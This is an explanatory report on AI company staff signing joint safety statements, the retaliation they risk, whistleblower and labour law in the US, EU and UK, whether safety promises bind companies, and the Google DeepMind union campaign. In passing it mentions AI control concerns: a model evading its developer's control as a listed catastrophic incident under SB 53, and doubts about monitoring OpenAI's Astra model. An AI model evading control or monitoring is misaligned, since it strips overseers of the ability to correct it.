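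A company head could sign the 2023 sentence without changing anything at work, because it contained no specific demands. But signing left a record that others could use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists the signatures of Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah alongside other evidence of how openly Anthropic's leaders discuss extreme risks. A chief executive who has signed also cannot easily deny later that the danger exists.

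Few employees seem to sign when organisers make a stronger demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Five Nobel laureates and several former members of Congress signed, but SiliconANGLE (2025) counted only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine months later, 863 people from those two companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day. The milder request probably explains much of the difference, but Guidelight and Encode also specifically recruited employees, many managers approved, and AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime.

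The Center for AI Safety was much more confrontational. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Most signers were outsiders, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by the time the center's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the dispute under the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public".

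Guidelight and Encode could hardly have run that campaign without losing the trust of Anthropic's staff, who supplied almost half of the July signatures. Outsiders can attack a company by name because they do not need its cooperation or its employees' goodwill, but they lack employees' bargaining power and inside knowledge.

Whistleblower support groups help people who have evidence to disclose, usually in private. The Signals Network offers legal and psychological support. The AI Whistleblower Initiative lets AI company staff anonymously ask outside experts whether a concern is well founded before they risk anything, without revealing confidential information. Some groups also help with legal costs. Psst, a non-profit for technology workers, comes closest to organising a joint statement. It stores people's information securely and can look for others with similar concerns, so that they don't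 have to come forward alone.

An engineer who has seen a falsified safety test can get more help from these groups than from a petition. The groups are less useful to someone who has seen nothing illegal but thinks the industry is moving too fast.

### Whose statement is it?

One objection to outside organisers is that they bring their own agenda. David Krueger, who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that many of the July signers probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to". That unease could have led to a demand for more safety staff, a request to employers or a call for a treaty. The signers instead endorsed a request for US government support, which suited both an organisation that lobbies governments and one that works on standards.

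Signing was voluntary, and the request was milder than laws Encode had already campaigned for. However, employees who receive a finished text can only accept or refuse it. Signers such as John Schulman, who also wanted companies to act without waiting for the government, could say so in a comment, but far fewer people read the comments than the statement.

A bigger danger may come after publication, when organisers or politicians cite the signatures in support of other proposals. Encode lobbies on many bills, and the July signers endorsed none of them. Organisers could avoid this by promising in advance not to claim the signers' support for any other proposal without asking them again.

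The objection about money is harder to assess because little is public. Much of the funding for AI safety work has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that the foundation brought in more political communications staff and changed its name after a run of critical press stories. The foundation also helps to fund Tarbell, a centre that pays for work by technology journalists. A sceptic could reasonably worry about the same donors supporting both campaigners and some of the reporters who cover them.

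None of this establishes that Moskovitz's money paid for the July statement or influenced its text. The Center for AI Safety is a partial counterexample, because it attacked Anthropic on the eve of the share sale despite having received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. But its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, so that campaign also had ties to the industry. The best-documented outside influence on the wording of *Pacing the Frontier* came from an employer, OpenAI.

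Soares complained that the July text was too soft, and organisers do have a reason to prefer soft texts, which can attract more signatures. Reporters put the number of signatures in the headline, and a long list is easier to show to donors than a well-judged sentence. But the July wording also won over an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy and opposes stopping AI development. The employee called the statement the first of its kind to seem "meaningfully reasonable". Employees who wrote their own letter would also have to choose between a stronger demand and more signatures.

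Organisers can avoid part of that choice by offering two texts. In 1986, physicists similarly had both a pledge and a milder letter to Congress on missile defence. AI company staff could sign a broad request to the government, and those who wanted to go further could also sign a letter to their employers. The letter to employers might attract embarrassingly few signatures, but managers would learn more from it about how many people wanted them to act.

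The main argument for using a non-profit is that employees lack the time, safety and neutral ground to organise across rival firms. This argument is strongest for holding signatories' names. An OpenAI engineer who collected signatures at Anthropic would be asking a competitor's staff to trust a stranger with their careers, and would have to explain the contact to managers at OpenAI. The argument is weaker for drafting, which a few employees can do in an evening. Staff who worry about an organiser's agenda could therefore write the statement themselves and have the non-profit only collect and check signatures.

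## Retaliation and legal protection for people who sign

No frontier company is publicly known to have dismissed anyone for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which is unsurprising because the two companies that employed most of the signers had endorsed it. Signers are at greater risk of retaliation when managers oppose a letter, as staff of the Environmental Protection Agency found in 2025. The people who organise a campaign are usually at the greatest risk.

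American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law or contract forbids. An employee dismissed for signing a statement therefore has to find a law that protects signing it. Labour law is most likely to cover a letter about jobs, and whistleblower law a report of danger, but often neither covers a public letter about the risks of AI.

### Dismissals at Google, Amazon and SpaceX

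In November 2019 Google fired four engineers. One of them, Rebecca Rivers, had helped create a petition against working with US Customs and Border Protection. Google said the four had broken its data-security rules, partly by looking through colleagues' documents and calendars. In December it fired a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser notice reminding colleagues of their right to organise.

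The engineers complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law at most private companies. A year later, its officials accused Google of illegally spying on staff and firing two of the five engineers. The officials had at first rejected the other three engineers' claims, but added them to the case in 2021. Google denied breaking the law and settled privately before the judge ruled. The engineers had waited more than two years, and the settlement left open whether the law protects a protest about an employer's customer.

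In April 2024 staff held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Google dismissed about 50 people, some of whom said they had only been nearby. They filed a complaint with the NLRB, which appears not to have published a decision. People dismissed for signing a letter would have a stronger case, because employees who occupy an office and refuse to leave can lose legal protection even if the law protects their cause.

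In 2020 Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two leaders of its employees' climate campaign, after they publicly criticised conditions in its warehouses. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. NLRB officials found merit in their complaint, and in 2021 Amazon agreed to pay their lost wages and to post a notice about employees' rights.

The closest precedent for a dismissal over an open letter comes from the rocket company SpaceX. In June 2022 employees circulated a letter that called Elon Musk's public behaviour a distraction and an embarrassment, and SpaceX dismissed several of the organisers within days. The National Labor Relations Board brought a case on behalf of eight people in January 2024. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the board's structure was unconstitutional, and a federal appeals court let it block the proceedings. In 2026 the board dropped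 the case, saying that SpaceX came under a different labour law, written for railways and airlines. The dismissed employees never got a decision on whether the law protected their letter.

People who refuse to sign may also face retaliation. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, declined to sign the 2023 letter demanding that the board resign, and wrote a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI later dismissed him. Aschenbrenner has said that the stated reason was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He suspects a link with the letter, but this is his side of the story.

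### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Contact with outsiders was also in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

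OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR.

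The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

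On 8 October they published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) lists the recipients as OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, Safety Advisory Group and Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking the concerns, reported in The Information, about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to restrict or drop METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, which it named in November as one of its four embedded assessors.

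Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing private or sensitive information, but nobody else has seen all of it. Nobody has suggested that the three lost their jobs over a petition, and their open letter came after the dismissals. Their case still matters to people deciding whether to sign something, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three allegedly broke cannot be sure they are following it. Wang warned those who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next, without being told why".

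### DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause

Google DeepMind's staff in London worried instead that their employer might sue them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023 and signed the April 2026 letter on military work, resigned on 20 October and published her reasons. Her contract contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori had always been ready to lose her job over her activism but thought "being sued by Google is different".

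Colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). OpenAI had presented the same kind of restriction to departing employees in its 2024 exit agreements, whereas many at DeepMind had accepted it as a condition of being hired, when they had little reason to think about what they might later want to say. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that Liguori looked into other frontier companies and found none with so restrictive a clause.

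Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). In early November a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. Google had also removed the post-employment ban from new contracts but left old contracts unchanged, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). By 1 December it was considering amending the old contracts too, Steinhorn reports.

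Google gave way on much of this within weeks of one person's decision to break the rule. But an executive's statement is easier to withdraw than a contract term, and this one protects only people who have already left. A current employee who signs a critical letter could still face discipline. It is doubtful that Google could have enforced a lifelong ban in court, but few engineers would want to test that against one of the world's richest companies. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an employee who told the *Post* that an unenforceable clause exists "to basically intimidate people".

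### Resigning alone

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more attention than any one name on the July statement. He could also be much blunter than the statement he had signed, and wrote of Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, that "neither company is acting responsibly". Many of the other signers would have refused to sign that sentence. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind with warnings of their own, according to Kanchwala in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

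Two senior people at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what Coxon had said and kept working there. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and said that he was speaking for himself. Anthropic evidently tolerates some very frank speech, but this is a management choice, and neither man had accused the company of breaking its own rules.

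Someone who resigns gives up a salary, any unvested shares and a say in what the company does next. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after resigning to find another sponsor or leave the country. People who sign a joint statement give up far less, provided their employer doesn't retaliate.

### How US labour law protects joint action

The main federal protection for joint action is section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It gives employees the right to form unions and to engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call the conduct it covers protected concerted activity. Employees do not need a union to use the right. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven non-union machinists in Baltimore who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

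A letter that several employees sign is clearly concerted activity. It is less clear whether they are acting for mutual aid or protection, which requires the letter to concern their interests as employees.

Employees may also pursue their interests as employees outside the company. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a paper company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter that urged readers to oppose a state "right-to-work" provision and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court ruled for the employees, holding that section 7 protects efforts to "improve their lot as employees through channels outside the immediate employee-employer relationship", including appeals to legislators. But it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to qualify, and left the NLRB to decide which ones.

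Employees can also lose protection by attacking the employer's product. The leading case is *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), known as *Jefferson Standard* after the employer. During a contract dispute, technicians at the company's television station handed out leaflets that accused the station of giving the city second-class programmes but did not mention the dispute. The station dismissed ten of them, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals as a response to disloyalty. Under later rulings, employees who appeal to the public should make clear that they are in a dispute with their employer, and must avoid statements that are recklessly or maliciously false or excessively disloyal.

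Mentioning the dispute does not always keep a statement protected. Workers seeking paid sick leave at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. The owner dismissed six of them. The NLRB sided with the workers, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that they had lost legal protection by attacking the safety of the food. The ruling binds courts in only seven central states, but it is still a warning to AI company staff, whose complaint about working conditions may easily become a claim that the product is unsafe.

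Even if the letter qualifies, the signer must show that signing it was a reason for the dismissal. The employer can then defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway, for instance over a breach of data rules. Employees have six months to file a charge. If they win, the board can order the company to reinstate them and repay their lost wages, but it cannot fine the company. For most of 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases.

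The Act excludes supervisors, defined as people who use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline or assign work to other employees, or who can effectively recommend such steps. Job titles don't determine who is a supervisor, so a researcher who is responsible for the performance of two junior colleagues may be one, and a "lead" who only gives technical advice may be an ordinary employee. An engineer who directs only AI agents is not a supervisor, because the definition requires authority over other employees. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy, even if nobody reports to them.

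### Two imagined letters

Suppose 50 employees of an AI company in San Francisco publish a letter in which they write that safety testers work 80 hours a week and that managers punish those who complain, and ask the company to hire more testers. A junior engineer who signs has a strong claim to protection, because hours and discipline are working conditions and the letter makes the dispute clear. The claim would weaken if the signers added that exhausted testers had let a dangerous model through. The company could then cite *Jefferson Standard* and the sandwich case, though the signers could answer that the hours they are disputing caused the danger.

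The same 50 people might instead ask Congress to limit automated AI research because it could cause mass deaths, without mentioning their own jobs. *Eastex* allows them to address Congress, but the junior engineer's claim would probably fail the requirement of "mutual aid or protection". In 2004 the NLRB held that section 7 did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had called for the patients' sake and not over their own working conditions. Engineers who sign because they fear for the public are in much the same position.

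The engineer could argue that automated AI research threatens researchers' own jobs. This is a better argument than saying a catastrophe would kill employees too, because a danger shared with everyone else is hardly a working condition. The letter itself would have to mention jobs, since under *Jefferson Standard* it is risky to raise an employment dispute only after the dismissal. Adding a paragraph about jobs would give the signers more legal protection, but it would also let critics call the letter self-interested, and some signers would be endorsing a concern they don't share.

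Section 7 does not protect research directors who hire and assign staff if they sign either letter. The signatures that matter most to a campaign therefore often come from the people with the least protection under labour law. Being hard to replace protects them more than the statute does. The Act does help directors in one situation, since a company may not dismiss a supervisor for refusing to punish employees illegally.

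California law may protect some signatories whom federal labour law does not. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. The state's highest court has read "political activities" broadly enough to include campaigning for a cause, and the sections do not exclude supervisors. The letter to Congress fits this definition better than it fits the kinds of activity that federal labour law protects. But an employer could argue that it punished a signatory over confidentiality or harm to its business, and no reported case seems to have addressed that argument for an AI safety letter.

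### Whistleblower law in December 2026

California's SB 53 was the first US state law with whistleblower protection written specifically for staff of frontier AI companies, and it has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion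 of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

Employees can take this information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A company may not use a contract to stop them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the company's response, and inform their directors every quarter. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report, a much heavier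 burden than it faces before the NLRB.

Other state laws are less specific but cover more people. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a manager. New York and Illinois also protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it would cause fewer than 50 casualties.

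Federal law has no equivalent for AI. The bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security lapses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already gives staff of listed companies some protection if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company's shares began trading in November. It could help someone who believes that Anthropic has misled investors about a safety risk, but not someone who thinks a disclosed risk is too high.

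European law gives more protection to people who go public. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2026. In Britain, workers can rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which has no section on AI but covers reports of danger to anyone's health or safety.

| | Who | What | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
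| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger or breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, certain managers and colleagues | Lawsuit, court order against retaliation, legal fees |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Breach of law or specific danger to the public | Manager or public body, usually after telling the employer | Job back, lost pay, possible punitive damages |
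| US bill, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Security lapse, breach of federal law or unaddressed danger | Regulators, Congress or a manager | Job back, double lost pay, damages |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff, shareholders | Breach of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employer or authority; the public under conditions | Employer must prove another cause; national law sets compensation |
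| UK, Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors and former staff | Crime, breach of legal duty, danger to health or safety, cover-up | Employer or listed regulator; the public under conditions | Compensation without a cap |

### Why a public letter falls outside

*Pacing the Frontier* shows how poorly a joint letter can fit these laws. A recruiter or pretraining engineer who signed would probably not count as a covered employee under SB 53. The signers warned of "a real risk" but described no specific model, incident or breach. They published the letter on a website, and SB 53 does not list the press or the public as recipients of protected disclosures. A signer might argue that the letter was a disclosure to a federal authority because it made a request to the US government, but it asked for a policy and reported no facts for an authority to investigate.

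The recipient would also have been a problem for a disclosure like the one Korbak describes, because METR is neither a public authority nor an OpenAI manager. SB 53 might have protected Korbak if he had given the state attorney general information about a catastrophic danger. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, even though the companies now rely on them to check safety commitments.

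In the EU, whistleblowers can go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within three months, or in some cases six. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority is likely to fail them. A letter from staff in Paris or Dublin could meet these conditions if it alleged that a company had skipped a risk assessment the AI Act requires, but not if it only complained that the industry is moving too fast, since that breaks no law.

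British law also allows some disclosures to the press, if the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and behaves reasonably overall. The worker must usually have told the employer or a regulator first, or have reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. But the courts require a disclosure to include enough factual detail to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, so a bare opinion that AI could be catastrophic is unlikely to qualify.

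The same distinction limits the protection British law gives against DeepMind's clause. A contract term is void as far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, so the clause could not lawfully stop Liguori from reporting evidence of a crime to the right recipient. Her view that no good technology can come from inside such a company is criticism without evidence of a particular offence, so to voice it she had to rely on Google's decision not to sue, or on a court's reluctance to enforce a lifelong ban.

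An employee with evidence can reduce the risk by leaving that evidence out of the letter. In California, a safety tester could report a dangerous result to the attorney general and separately sign a public letter containing only opinions and a request. SB 53 would protect the tester for making the report but not for signing the letter. If the company then dismissed the tester and blamed the letter, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester even without the report.

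## Whether a statement can bind a company

Even full legal protection does not let the people who sign a statement force the company to do what they ask. The company can be forced to do it only if it has a duty that somebody can enforce, usually under a contract, a law or a settlement.

### Why signatures create no duty

A contract needs the agreement of at least two parties, and in American and English law each party normally gives something in return for what it gets. When employees sign a petition, the company has not agreed to anything.

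The signers cannot make a promise on the company's behalf either. An engineer may have authority to approve code or order equipment, but no outsider could reasonably think that an engineer can commit the company to halting a training run. A chief executive has wide authority to make contracts, but Dario Amodei's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* and Anthropic's own endorsement only supported a request to the US government and promised nothing on the company's behalf.

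Companies sometimes respond to their staff by announcing a policy, and American courts have treated some written policies as part of the employment contract. Employers can often still withdraw them. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company, told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, unless a change materially affected its business plan. It dropped the policy in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled that an employer may end such an open-ended policy even if the stated condition has not occurred, provided that it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits that staff have already earned. A policy on safety testing would be even easier to end, because staff would struggle to name an earned benefit they had lost.

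### Promises that OpenAI and Anthropic dropped

OpenAI and Anthropic have each abandoned a prominent safety promise. Neither company made its promise in response to an employee letter, but a promise made in response to one would have had the same legal standing.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that much. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. In 2026 Tech Brew summarised *New Yorker* reporting that put the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 per cent.

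OpenAI never had to announce that it was breaking the promise, because it had never explained how the promise would be measured. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule. Staff who want computing power for safety work should ask for a fixed amount each quarter and for someone independent to see the records.

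Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause training. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

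Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument, but it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

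Anthropic kept a conditional version, promising to stay in line with the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This works like an employee's conditional signature, except that employees can count the names on a list, while Anthropic itself judges whether it is confident. Anthropic can also change the terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fourth revision in under five months.

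### Who can enforce a demand

Employees who want more than a voluntary commitment have several legal routes, and on most of them somebody else does the enforcing.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract term | The employee | Covers only that person's own job |
| Collective agreement | The union or its members, depending on the country | The employer has to agree to the terms |
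| Statute | Usually a public official | Legislators may want less than the signers do |
| Settlement with an attorney general | The attorney general | The official needs a legal case to begin with |
| Company charter | Shareholders, or a body the charter gives powers to | Whoever controls enough votes can amend it |
| Shareholder resolution | Shareholders | Usually only advisory |
| Consumer and securities law | Regulators, customers and investors | Forbids deception but allows a change of plan |

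An employment contract could give an engineer the right to refuse work on weapons. An engineer dismissed for refusing could sue, but a court would probably award money rather than order the company to give the job back. The term would not stop a colleague from doing the same work. Sought-after recruits are best placed to ask for such a term before they sign.

A statute can also make a company's own promises binding. Frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

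It therefore matters which document contains a promise. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the February policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so California may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees who win a concession could ask the company to write it into the compliance document as well. A fine of $1 million would hardly trouble a frontier company, but it might worry about a court finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

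A settlement, such as OpenAI's agreement with California, is harder to escape because the company cannot end it alone. But the former employees who wrote to the attorneys general have no right to enforce the terms. They depend on elected officials to do that, and those officials' successors may care less about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their shareholders can sue directors who neglect the company's stated public benefit. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so employees who together own $2 million worth could sue. They would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have approved it.

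A charter can also give power to people with no shares. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five members with no financial interest in the company, who would eventually choose most of its directors. Employees could appeal to the trustees, who could replace directors but would not have to act on a petition. Even so, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on what could make a listed AI company delay a training run, treats a board accountable to something other than the share price as the only mechanism that might work.

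Shareholder resolutions are weaker. The Amazon employees' climate resolution was only a request for a report, and shareholders rejected it. At Alphabet, the two founders control just over half the votes, so no resolution can pass without the support of at least one of them.

Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to customers, and under securities law, investors can sue over false statements that affected the value of their shares. A company that claimed to have run a safety test it had skipped would risk liability under either. A company that promised to run the test next year and then openly dropped the plan would usually not be liable, unless it had never meant to keep the promise. Courts also tend to dismiss vague assurances as sales talk. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer goals to promises, and Anthropic describes the targets in its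 new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

### Agreements between companies to slow down

Many safety demands make sense only if several companies accept them together, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to train models more slowly, customers would get new products later and might pay more for old ones. Federal and state officials could sue, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

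Good intentions are a poor defence in competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because competitors cannot defend themselves under the Sherman Act by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Governments have also brought cases over agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for restricting competition over technology to clean diesel exhaust.

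Those carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public. A court might see a difference if AI companies held back technology that they believe endangers it. It would still accept a shared test for dangerous capabilities much more readily than a joint limit on computing power, because common standards can help customers compare products.

Competitors may lobby a government together, even for a law that would restrict competition, a right the Supreme Court recognised in 1961. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the companies that endorsed it, were therefore on safe legal ground when they addressed the US government. A company may also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. A public promise to slow down if rivals do is less clearly lawful. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts,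 for using an earnings call to offer its only rival a truce on prices. Conditional safety measures are easier to justify than conditional prices, but the case still gives companies' lawyers a reason for caution.

Congress could remove the uncertainty by passing an antitrust exemption. Until it does, companies can describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Employees whose managers cite antitrust law as the reason for doing nothing could ask whether the company has made such a request.

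### The Google DeepMind union campaign

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to turn their demands into a collective agreement, the terms an employer negotiates with a union. They began organising after Google deleted its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In early May 2026, a week after Google signed its Pentagon contract, they asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite.

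The CWU reported that 98 per cent had voted in favour, but only its members at DeepMind took part (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). People who have already joined a union can be expected to want it recognised, so the figure is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

The staff wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI and to restore the deleted promise. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Managers had repeatedly told staff that the Israeli military used their work only for administration. In Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, one employee replied that even administrative use made what the employee called genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient".

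Google refused voluntary union recognition in a letter of 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the offer opened an extendable negotiating period of 20 working days. The talks failed. John Chadfield of the union complained that management had left them to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

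On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, puts the number of staff covered at roughly 1,000. The organisers hope that OpenAI and Anthropic employees in Britain will copy them.

A change in the law has helped the campaign. To get an application accepted, the unions must show that at least 10 per cent of the group are members, here 100 to 120 people. Until April they would also have needed evidence that most of the group was likely to support recognition. In a ballot they would have needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of 40 per cent of everyone entitled to vote. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that a simple majority of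 votes is now enough. In a group of 1,200, the old rule required at least 480 votes in favour, whereas 301 are now enough if 601 people vote.

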